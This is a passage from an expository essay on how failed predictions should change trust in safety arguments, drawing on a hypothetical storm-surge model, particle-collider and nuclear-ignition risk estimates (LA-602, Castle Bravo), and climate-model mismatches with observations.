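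Her example of a successful diagnosis comes from the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which measured how much the sun bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror, but he believed in Einstein's theory, which only made supporters of Newton more suspicious. A detailed analysis of the data justified the diagnosis, because it pointed to the mirror regardless of what anyone thought of Einstein's theory.

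A survey of the river mouth could do the same for the town. Suppose that before the prediction failed, the engineers thought there was a 62% chance that they had the funnel's shape right. If the shape is wrong, the model has only a 0.3 chance of predicting the river mouth correctly, whether or not it has the wind right. These figures give the 0.7 used above (0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.3). If the survey shows that the shape was wrong, the failed prediction is no evidence about the wind, and the danger returns to 4.9%. If the shape was right, the danger rises to 25%. After the failure, the engineers should think there is about a 79% chance that the survey will find the shape wrong, and the earlier figure of 9% is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances.

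The survey is useful only if it would have revealed a wrong shape. Likewise, a successful prediction is weak evidence if a model with an unsound assumption would probably have made it too. In the first calculation, such a model had a 0.3 chance of predicting the river mouth correctly. If that chance were 0.9, a correct prediction would lower the danger only from 4.9% to 4.7%. Mayo would not accept the initial probabilities behind these figures, but they illustrate why she gives little credit for passing an easy test. Parker notes that someone who takes Mayo's approach would ask whether the claim that a model is adequate for its purpose has itself passed a severe test.

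Mayo's approach is hard to apply when nobody can tell which assumption caused the failed prediction. Unlike a scientist, the engineers can't leave the question open, because they have to advise the hospital. Whoever makes a safety case has the burden of proof, so the engineers can't trust the shared assumption just because they have no grounds for blaming it.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

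In the first calculation, 0.04 of the initial 0.049 came from the possibility that the shared assumption was unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to a whole safety argument. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The chance of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report claimed.

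More precise calculations would do little to lower the total risk. If experts lowered the claimed risk to one in a trillion, or showed that their assumptions ruled out the catastrophe entirely, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. For a claim like that, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a mistake. The same would be true of the wartime calculation that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere.

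Mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. In hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill, about 1 to 2% of doses involve an error. Researchers who checked a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed. An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

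One example is a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the moon or the stars. The argument had around 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each, it would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The physicists did make a mistake, which was to treat the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it was, since nobody could have observed its destruction. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so the mistake had not hidden a real danger.

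The formula also shows how a failed neighbouring prediction changes the total risk when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose such a failure is 14 times as likely if the argument is flawed as if it is sound, as in the river-mouth example. The chance of a flaw then rises from 0.1% to about 1.4%, and the total risk from about 1 in a million to 14 in a million. The experts' figure of one in a billion doesn't change, because it assumes the argument is sound. If a risk estimate also predicts how often smaller, more common disasters should happen, Ord and colleagues recommend checking the estimate against those disasters.

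They answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed. That is true in general, but a risk of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also answer the objection that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could make anything acceptable. They reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. For a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. They also argued that black holes which did not evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would have been dangerous too. Their third argument was that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain stars. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent,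 the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The gain is much smaller if both arguments need the same assumption.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the collider. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make an activity dangerous, so the estimate has to come from what else people know about the hazard. Ord and colleagues see no plausible way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, for example, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

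### How large was the error?

The calculations so far have treated predictions as simply right or wrong, but the engineers also know that theirs was 0.6 metres too low. In 2001, the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that uses this kind of information. They add a term for the difference between reality and the model's best output. In the simplified form used by O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, the equation is

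z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is an observation, such as a height on the gauge, and x is the conditions, such as the strength of the storm. η is the model's output, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and ε is the measurement error. The discrepancy, δ, is an unknown curve showing how far the model is from reality under each set of conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent their uncertainty about this curve with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. In O'Hagan's examples the distribution starts centred on zero, and the data then change it.

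O'Hagan shows what can go wrong without this term. A machine turns effort, x, into work. In the model, work is βx, where β is the machine's ideal efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. Friction reduces the real output to 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x). Fitting the model to unlimited data for efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives a β of 0.565, so more data only makes the user surer of the wrong value. The fitted model predicts 3.39 units of work for an effort of 6, when the true figure is 3.0, and 11.3 for an effort of 20, when the true figure is 6.5.

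The example comes from *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014), which then adds the discrepancy term. The term corrects predictions within the range of the data, and more data improve those predictions but not ones outside the range. For any value of β, some discrepancy curve makes the equation fit perfectly, so the data can't show how much of the output comes from the machine's efficiency and how much from the model's error. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero, leaving only the original model.

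The remedy is to learn about the discrepancy between the model and reality. For example, friction in the machine has no effect at zero effort and reduces output more as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they made realistic assumptions of this kind. To predict beyond the data, users also need to know how the model goes wrong in conditions they have not observed, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

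Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, say that existing methods have largely failed to solve the problem of prediction beyond the data. Their own method accurately predicted how mirrors used in making computer chips would respond to temperatures far above those in the data. But users have to specify in advance the model's average error over chosen ranges of conditions, which is zero by default, and the observations don't contain that information.

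For the town, the great storm lies outside the data. If the error on the open coast would also be 0.6 metres, the surge will reach 4.8 metres and the hospital will stay dry. If the error grows in proportion to the surge, the surge will reach 5.5 metres and flood the hospital. If the engineers assume the discrepancy shrinks to zero away from their data, their estimate remains the original 4.2 metres. They need physical reasons of the kind Baumberger and colleagues ask for to choose between these figures.

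### Are the probabilities just guesses?

The main objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probabilities that go into them. The engineers have no record of a thousand similar towns from which they could learn how often a shared assumption is sound. People make the same complaint about the confidence figures in safety cases for AI systems. There are more careful ways to get such numbers from experts, but they can't give the experts knowledge they lack. *Tony O'Hagan's Research* describes one set of documents, templates and software for eliciting experts' probabilities, which O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley introduced in 2008.

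Dorling replies that a conclusion deserves trust if it still holds after reasonable changes in the inputs. In the river-mouth example, for any initial probability of the shared assumption from 0.8 to 0.99, a failure multiplies the danger by between about 3.5 and 6 without the doubtful funnel, and by less than 2 with it. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the funnel makes a large difference, even if they don't trust any single figure.

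The result depends more on how likely the prediction was to fail even if the shared assumption was sound. At the 5% used in the first calculation, the danger was 25%. At 1%, it would be 36%, and at 15% it would be 14%. The probability of such a failure is also the easiest number to adjust after the fact, so the engineers should write it down beforehand too.

Ord and colleagues make a similar reply about their own formula by considering the possibility that they are mistaken. Even if there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and that people should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

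Rough probabilities are more useful for rejecting a safety case than for accepting one. If the town can tolerate only a one in 10,000 chance of flooding the hospital, the engineers can reject their case without knowing whether the chance is 9% or 25%. To accept it, they would need good evidence that an unsound assumption is extremely unlikely, or that the hospital would almost certainly stay dry even if an assumption were unsound.

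## What do the early nuclear weapon calculations show?

American weapons physicists made two predictions whose outcomes are on record. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, they calculated that the explosion could not ignite the Earth's atmosphere, and it did not. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, expected the Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but it released about 15.

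Bravo took place on 1 March at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, and within hours fallout reached nearby inhabited atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, report that about 665 island residents received excessive doses and that the Americans had to evacuate Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. No other American nuclear test caused immediate harm to civilians. The high yield may not have been the only cause. Kunkle and Ristvet also examine a shift in the winds.

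Both predictions concern energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Anyone who still relied on the ignition result in 1954 had to decide whether the wrong prediction for Bravo cast doubt on it.

### Why the air should not burn

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He thought the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting off the surrounding air. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult the physicist Arthur Compton, and the two agreed that further experiments were needed. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce a high enough temperature or pressure, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

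Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after the first test. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The region loses energy mainly because hot nuclei pass some of theirs to the surrounding electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these rays, so the energy escapes.

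The three physicists did not know the true rate of gain, so they deliberately exaggerated it. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely reaction could supply, and that all the energy stays where it is released. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch, at any speed. In reality, nuclei repel each other electrically, so slow ones seldom get that close.

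Even with these assumptions, the losses were always greater than the gains. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and found it "disquieting" that it falls as the air gets hotter. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher quotes their lowest figure, about 1.6 at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV. At that temperature, a fire could spread only if the true rate of gain were 60% higher than their exaggerated one.

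That margin is safer than it sounds, because 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air in a real nuclear explosion at a few million degrees, more than 10,000 times lower. According to LA-602, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach the dangerous range. LA-602 also predicts a further loss of energy if the heated region became very large, because the radiation would then collide with electrons and carry away more of their energy. It concludes that this loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with such bombs.

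They did not rule out that a more complex kind of burning could sustain itself in the atmosphere, or that even a fire that went out within a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

### What went wrong at Bravo

The usual explanation for Bravo's yield is that its designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers supposedly counted on the lithium-6 and expected almost no energy from the lithium-7, but the lithium-7 reacted too and roughly doubled the yield. This account appears in popular histories and in internal Los Alamos documents.

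Bates and Chadwick (2024), who are both at Los Alamos, call this explanation of the extra energy false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They found that part of the story is true, which makes the explanation plausible. Physicists had not studied the lithium-7 reaction in detail before the test. One of the first papers on it appeared on the day of the explosion, and by July the laboratory had raised its estimate of how often the reaction occurs by a factor of more than six.

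But when physicists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer programs, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Peter Rambo at the Livermore laboratory got similar results in a separate check using Livermore's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the early physicists made some other error, perhaps in how they modelled materials at extreme pressures and temperatures, but they admit that this is speculation and that the real reason may never be fully understood. Their article gives the result of the new calculation without the details, so outsiders have to rely on the agreement between the two laboratories.

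The lithium story lasted for decades because the mistake was real, happened at the right time, and would have had an effect in the right direction. But this doesn't show that the mistake was large enough to account for the yield. The town's engineers could make a similar error if they found a mistake in their map of the river mouth and stopped looking.

### A bound and a best estimate

The figure of 6 megatons was a best estimate, so it could have been too high or too low. LA-602 instead calculated a bound, a value that the true rate of fusion in hot air should not exceed. It needed only to show that fusion would release energy more slowly than the air lost it, and its assumptions were chosen so that most mistakes would make the air look more dangerous than it was.

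The direction of an error can matter more than its size. If Bravo had released 2.4 megatons, the prediction would have been wrong by the same factor of 2.5, but the islanders would probably have been in less danger. Later measurements showed that the ignition calculation was also considerably wrong, but on the safe side, because nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Wiescher calls their estimate of the fusion rate crude but most likely a reliable upper limit.

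A measurement may contradict a model's best estimate but still fall within its upper bound. Suppose the town's wall were seven metres high, and the engineers exaggerated the wind and other inputs until the model gave surges 50% above their best estimates. Their upper bounds would be 6.3 metres at the hospital and 3.0 metres in the river mouth. The gauge reading of 2.6 metres is well above the best estimate of 2.0, but below the bound. The engineers' forecast for the river mouth would be poor, but their safety argument would still have passed its test. They could not make this argument with the real wall, because it is only five metres high and the bound at the hospital is 6.3 metres.

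The same distinction affects how much Bravo should have lowered trust in the ignition result. Suppose that in 1954 the ignition argument had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, such as a missing reaction. Suppose also that best estimates for new weapons would miss by a factor of two or more 30% of the time if the argument was sound and 60% of the time if it was flawed, because the same gaps in knowledge could cause both the flaw and the miss. Bravo's miss would then have raised the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 2%.

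Suppose the physicists had also calculated the highest yield Bravo could possibly have, exaggerating every source of energy as in LA-602, and the explosion had exceeded that as well. If this would happen 1% of the time when the ignition argument is sound and 30% of the time when it is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have risen to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a result that exceeds one upper bound should reduce trust in another much more than a missed best estimate does.

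### What the two calculations shared

To predict Bravo's yield, the physicists had to work out how a complicated device would burn and how its materials would behave under extreme conditions. The ignition argument required only rough estimates of how fast nuclei in hot air could react and how fast hot electrons lose energy. If Bates and Chadwick are right to suspect the description of materials, the error in the Bravo prediction came from something the ignition argument hardly depends on.

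Bravo would be more worrying if a neglected lithium reaction had spoiled the prediction. Both calculations relied on the physicists not having missed an important reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions doesn't protect against an unknown one. The new calculations remove most of the evidence that a neglected reaction spoiled the Bravo prediction, but there is still evidence that weapons physicists in early 1954 knew too little about one of the reactions in their fuel.

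Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 leaves out a reaction in air, in which neutrons from the explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Nuclear tests produced so much of this carbon that its share in the atmosphere doubled in the 1960s. The reaction did not help to ignite the air, but its omission shows that the list of reactions was incomplete.

The two calculations were also connected through the size of the bombs. Part of the reassurance in LA-602 was that only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could heat the air to the dangerous range, so anyone who relied on that part for a new weapon had to predict its yield. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the prediction. Even if the air temperature had risen by the same factor, it would still have been thousands of times below the dangerous range, so the margin was large enough to absorb the error whatever its cause.

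If the safety factor had been near 1.6 at temperatures that bombs could actually reach, an error of 2.5 in the exaggerated fusion rate would have been enough to reverse the conclusion, unless the extra loss expected in very large heated regions made up for it. For this reason, physicists reconsidered the margin when they planned larger bombs and underwater tests, where the surroundings are denser and contain more hydrogen. Wiescher reports that they kept this concern secret, while the admiral in charge of the underwater tests assured the public that the sea would not explode.

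### Was the confidence justified?

Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for flawed arguments, uses the two calculations together in *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity. According to a 2020 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, his main concern is that the model behind the ignition result might have been wrong. The reviewer explains that the same physicists also judged that lithium-7 would not ignite, and Bravo proved them wrong. On this view, Bravo is evidence about how reliable such calculations were at the time, as well as about any physical assumption they shared.

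A reader of the review replied that the physicists would have had to be very wrong for the air to burn, recalling a wartime study with a safety margin of about ten million. A figure recalled from memory is not reliable, but the reply does point to a weakness in the comparison. Two calculations by the same people can have very different chances of giving the wrong answer if only one of them has a wide margin. The comparison is also weaker if Bates and Chadwick are right about lithium-7. It still has some value, because the physicists underpredicted the yield by a factor of two or more, and outsiders can't easily tell from an unexplained error which other calculations to trust.

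The survival of the atmosphere is only weak evidence that the physicists were right to be confident, though people sometimes treat it as proof. If the information available in 1945 had justified only 90% confidence, the test would still have had a 90% chance of ending well. And as with the particle accelerators, nobody would have survived to record a failure.

The physicists were not equally confident. Bethe told the science writer John Horgan that he had been completely certain at the time of the first test (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). But Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) report in *#72*, an interview with Ord, that many atomic scientists feared their calculations might be missing something. Compton reportedly wanted the project to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow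 Up the World* traces this threshold to a 1959 magazine article and adds that nobody could check the scientists' figures before the explosion.

A wide margin can make ignition very unlikely without showing that the risk meets Compton's standard. To show that, the physicists would have needed grounds for thinking that the chance of a fatal omission was also below a few in a million, and in 1945 they had no measurements of the main reaction. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?*, Wiescher says that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their models were, but that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

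The best support for the ignition result came from later work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at Livermore, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a fire. Igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with 20 times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for a particle accelerator at the Oak Ridge laboratory, where Alexander Zucker and others measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found a lower rate than the one assumed in LA-602, which was direct evidence that the assumption had been an exaggeration. The accelerator began operating in 1952, seven years after the first test, so the people who approved that test did not have these measurements.

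## Which climate-model failures leave the main conclusions standing?

Scientists can now check many more predictions from climate models than the two early ones the weapons physicists left, because satellite records cover over 45 years and ground records go back further. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce the trends in these records and sorts 27 trends into four groups.

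They call ten of the trends successes because most models get both the direction and the size right. Seven are partial successes, where models get the direction right but not the size. Six are discrepancies, where models and observations disagree about a substantial trend. They leave four undecided because the records are doubtful, natural fluctuations are too large, or the models may be right for the wrong reasons.

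| Trend | In the models | In the observations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average temperature | Rising | Rising by about the same amount | Success |
| Temperature of the tropical atmosphere | Rising, too fast in most simulations | Rising | Partial success |
| Moisture in the air near the ground in dry regions | Rising | No rise on average | Discrepancy |
| Winter jet stream over the North Atlantic | Almost unchanged | Much stronger | Discrepancy |
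| Strength of the tropical Hadley circulation | Weakening | Strengthening, but the data may be wrong | Uncertain |

Even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s predicted the rise in global temperature, along with faster warming over land and in the Arctic. This supports the main conclusions of climate science, that greenhouse gases are warming the planet and that adding more will warm it further.

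Christy used the tropical atmosphere to argue against the models. Improved data showed substantial warming there, but most simulations still warm too fast. Simpson and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a combination of natural fluctuations, errors in the models' inputs, a wrong pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific and faulty measurements. They also think climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, is probably too high in some models. Christy was therefore right that the mismatch matters for the size of future warming, at least in those models.

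Warmer air can hold more water vapour, about 7% more per degree, and climate models correctly reproduce the increase in the total amount in the atmosphere. But they predict nearly the same percentage increase near the ground in dry regions, where observations show none. In the western United States, the amount of vapour has even fallen slightly since 1980, according to *Regional drying over the Western U.S. driven by enhanced atmospheric subsidence*. Warmer air gains vapour only if there is water to evaporate. Allan and Douville (2023) explain in *An even drier future for the arid lands* that land warms faster than the sea, which cannot supply enough moisture for the air over land to keep up. The models' error can lead wildfire planners to underestimate the risk, because dry air dries out the plants that burn.

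The North Atlantic jet stream is a band of strong westerly wind that affects how much rain and snow Europe gets in winter. *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet* (Blackport and Fyfe, 2022) found that the jet sped up by 0.52 metres per second per decade between 1951 and 2020. The models' average was about a twentieth of that. None of the 303 simulations from 44 models matched the observed increase, and only four reached half of it.

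Blackport and Fyfe then looked for the cause. The upper air over the tropics warmed less in reality than in the models, which should have weakened the jet, so correcting this would make the mismatch worse. They could not explain the mismatch by sea temperatures, by the winds that circle the pole in the stratosphere, or by the jet's usual speed and position in the models. Models with finer grids did no better. The remaining explanations are that the models underestimate slow natural fluctuations or that they respond wrongly to human emissions, and both may be partly right. Blackport and Fyfe conclude that in either case, projections of winter winds and rainfall in Europe may be unreliable. If emissions are responsible, winters could become wetter in northern Europe and drier in southern Europe much faster than the models project.

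### Five reasons for a mismatch

Simpson and colleagues list five possible sources of a mismatch, and some of them are not errors in the model.

A model may fail because it responds wrongly to an outside influence, such as greenhouse gases. This failure is the most serious for a projection, because the same response produces the forecast of future change. Simpson and colleagues think many of the known mismatches probably come from badly represented processes.

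A model may also have the wrong amount of natural variability. Modellers run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions to get a range of possible histories. If the model's natural swings are too small, that range will be too narrow, and the real history may fall outside it even if the average response is right. This error does less damage to a forecast of the average than to a safety argument, which usually depends on how bad things could get. *Confronting Earth System Model Trends with Observations* (Johnson, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 workshop on comparing models with observations also discussed a possible "signal-to-noise" problem, in which models respond too weakly to outside influences compared with their random fluctuations.

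Some model failures come from wrong inputs. Older climate models did not reproduce the weakening of summer storms in the northern hemisphere, but newer ones do. Some researchers attribute the improvement to better aerosol data, although so far they have shown this rigorously in only one model. Wrong inputs do not discredit a model's equations, but according to Parker they can still make the model fail in a particular use.

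The observations may be wrong too. The Hadley circulation is a loop in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. There are few direct measurements of its strength, so scientists rely on reanalyses, which combine past observations with a weather model to reconstruct the atmosphere. The reanalyses show the circulation strengthening while climate models show it weakening, and there are signs that the reanalyses are in error.

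Finally, the comparison itself may be unfair. The Earth has had only one history, in which natural fluctuations pushed temperatures up or down. Averaging many simulations removes such fluctuations, so Simpson and colleagues advise comparing observations with individual simulations. Christy compared them with an average. Using individual simulations makes the mismatch he found less striking but does not remove it, since most simulations also warm too fast.

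### Failures that disappeared

Some mismatches went away when scientists improved the data or the comparison. One study reported that the coldest night of the year was getting colder across the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Models predicted the opposite, so some scientists suggested that they were missing a change in weather patterns caused by the warming Arctic. Blackport, Sigmond and Screen (2024), in *Models and observations agree on fewer and milder midlatitude cold extremes*, found that the trend came largely from changes in data coverage, as fewer stations were reporting from the warmer, southern part of the region.

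Suppose that on the coldest night of the year, five southern stations record −10 °C and five northern ones −30 °C, an average of −20 °C. Every station then warms by one degree, but one southern station closes. The average of the remaining nine is −20.1 °C, so the region seems to have cooled although every part of it has warmed. Once researchers corrected for the missing stations, the actual observations showed a weak warming, well within the range of the models.

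Early studies also found that the tropics were expanding much faster than in the models. Newer reanalyses, better measures of where the tropics end, and an allowance for natural fluctuations made the difference minimal. Part of the apparent slowdown in global warming after 1998 likewise arose because one widely used record had too few measurements from the Arctic.

These corrections all favoured the models, but not every correction has. The satellite record that had shown the most warming in the tropical atmosphere shows much less after a recent revision, which made the mismatch with the models worse. This is evidence against the fair suspicion that scientists re-examine their data only when the models fail, which would let errors that make the models look good survive.

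### Chance failures and lucky successes

Simpson and colleagues warn that anyone who checks enough variables, regions and periods will find some failures by chance, and that failures are probably easier to publish than successes. Suppose a perfect model has a 5% chance of missing each trend through bad luck. If the 27 trends in the review were independent, the model would have about a 75% chance of missing at least one, and would miss between one and two on average.

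A single mismatch is weak evidence unless the critic also says how many comparisons they made to find it. Chance is a poor explanation for the jet stream mismatch, however. One trend in a few hundred might narrowly exceed all 303 simulations by luck, but the observed increase was more than twice as large as the trend in nearly all of them, and about 20 times the models' average. Blackport and Fyfe also tried other starting years for trends ending in 2020, and every trend that began between the mid-1920s and the mid-1960s was outside the models' range. A trend starting in 1901 was only at the edge of the range, so the choice of period has some effect.

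Some successes are less impressive than they look. One generation of models reproduced the shrinking of Arctic sea ice, but only in simulations where the planet warmed more than it really had. If a simulation needs 1.5 °C of warming to lose as much ice as the Earth lost with 1 °C, it loses a third less ice per degree. A planner who relied on it would overestimate how much ice would remain after a given amount of warming. Natural fluctuations may explain part of this difference, because they probably sped up the real loss of ice.

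Most models match the rise in global temperature, which is their main success, but they simulate too much warming in the tropical Pacific, which suggests that they simulate too little elsewhere. The match is still evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it is weaker evidence that the models have the strength of each process right.

### Detail that is not real

People planning for climate change usually want to know about one city, lake or river, and modern climate models produce maps that seem to provide this information. In *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard argue that much of this local information is an illusion. They blame "pseudo-detail", small-scale features that modellers distort or even invent because doing so makes the model as a whole work better for certain purposes.

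The first example comes from the Manhattan Project. John von Neumann's team was simulating shock waves, but their calculation was too coarse to follow the sudden change in pressure at the front of the wave, so it produced false ripples near the front. The team suppressed the ripples by giving the fluid an artificial viscosity, or stickiness, far higher than that of any real fluid. The simulation then gave reliable results for the wave as a whole, though anyone who used it to learn the fluid's viscosity would have been badly wrong.

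Climate models contain similar devices. In one description of clouds, the simulated drops and ice particles sometimes grew unrealistically large, so the programmers added a rule that breaks them up. Winsberg and colleagues say this rule does not correspond to a real process. Other models include nonexistent coastal wetlands because they help connect the land and ocean parts of the program.

Some global climate models misrepresent the Great Lakes of North America, which matters for local planning because the lakes warm and cool more slowly than the land, add moisture to the air and cause heavy snowfall on nearby shores. In *Large lakes in climate models*, Briley, Rood and Notaro (2021) examined how 39 global models treat the lakes. They could confirm that only 13 simulate all five as lakes that exchange heat with the air and can freeze. Five models treat some or all of the lakes as ocean,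 and three treat them as a motionless wet surface. In several others, the land and ocean parts of the program contradict each other, so both or neither are active over a lake.

Briley and colleagues say that a model represents Lake Superior if it has something like a lake in the right place, but resolves it only if it reproduces how the water and the air above it behave. They found that none of the 39 models fully resolves the lake. Of the 13 with lakes, most simulate only the vertical movement of heat in the water, and only four have grid cells of one degree (roughly 100 kilometres) or less.

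This evidence concerns how the models were built and doesn't measure how wrong their forecasts are. Briley and colleagues had not yet tested whether models with lakes predict the region's weather better, and they caution that including a lake doesn't guarantee it. But a model without lakes cannot simulate how the loss of lake ice changes snowfall. Planners also can't safely correct its forecasts by subtracting past errors, because the errors will change as the lakes change.

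### Cancelling errors in the Colorado River

The flow of the Colorado River depends on how much rain and snow falls in its basin and on how much of that water evaporates or is taken up by plants. Lehner, Wood and colleagues (2019), in *The potential to reduce uncertainty in regional runoff projections from climate models*, found that models differ widely in how strongly river flow responds to changes in rainfall and temperature. Hoerling, Eischeid and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Effects of Precipitation on Future Colorado River Flow*, write the relation as

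ΔQ ≈ a ΔP + b ΔT.

ΔQ is the change in flow, ΔP is the change in precipitation (rain and snow), and ΔT is the change in temperature. The constants a and b measure how sensitive the river's flow is to precipitation and temperature.

One model that Lehner's team studied agreed well with the others on the projected change in the upper Colorado's flow. Winsberg and colleagues report that it did so because gross errors in the two sensitivities cancelled out. Its response to temperature was physically unrealistic, partly because of crude assumptions about how plants use water.

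To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose the real river gains 2% in flow for each 1% of extra precipitation and loses 5% for each degree of warming, while in a faulty model the figures are 0.4% and 1%. If precipitation increases by 5% and the temperature rises by 2 °C, flow stays the same in both. If the same warming comes without the extra precipitation, the real river loses 10% of its flow, but the model's river loses only 2%. According to Hoerling and colleagues, natural variation alone typically changes the basin's precipitation by about 5% from one decade to another, so a water manager could easily face such a case.

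Hoerling and colleagues partly avoid the problem by taking only changes in temperature and precipitation from the models, not river flow. They combine these changes with estimates of how river flow responds to them, based on observations and separate land-surface studies. Estimates of the temperature response still range from a 3% to a 10% loss of flow per degree of warming. For 2026 to 2050, the researchers find that changes in precipitation alone could alter flow by −25% to +40% compared with 2000 to 2020.

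This removes the cancelling errors, but the result still depends on the models' predicted precipitation. On average, the models predict enough extra precipitation in the upper basin to increase the flow by 5 to 7%. The basin lies in the western United States, where the air has become slightly drier, although in most models it became moister. The precipitation and humidity predictions may share an assumption about how moisture reaches the region, and a water manager should want to know whether they do before counting on the extra precipitation.

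### Which failures stay local

Errors over the Great Lakes have little effect on a model's global temperature because the lakes cover only about one two-thousandth of the Earth's surface. Even an error of 20 watts per square metre over the lakes would average 0.01 watts per square metre over the planet. By Hourdin and colleagues' estimate for tuning, that would change the global temperature by at most about 0.015 °C. An error of one watt per square metre in the formula for clouds would change it far more if it occurred in every grid box, because its global average would also be one watt per square metre.

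Winds and rainfall are harder to predict than global temperature because they can depend on opposing effects that largely cancel. As Blackport and Fyfe describe, the warming Arctic tends to weaken the jet stream, while the warming upper air of the tropics tends to strengthen it. If the tropical effect is 10 units and the Arctic effect is −9, the jet strengthens by 1 unit. A tropical effect 20% larger would triple that to 3 units. By contrast, a 20% error in the response to greenhouse gases would change the projected warming by only about 20% and would not change its direction.

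A model can therefore be sound for one purpose but not another. A failure is likely to stay local if it affects a small area, or if it concerns a small difference between large opposing effects and that difference hardly affects the global result. The mismatch in the tropical Pacific meets neither condition, because temperatures there affect clouds and winds far away.

More detailed models do not necessarily solve the local problem. Briley and colleagues recommend regional models, which simulate a smaller area in more detail and can represent lakes realistically. Winsberg and colleagues are more doubtful, because a regional model takes the weather at its edges from a global one. If the global model sends too few storms across the Atlantic, a detailed model of Europe will also get the amount of rain wrong.

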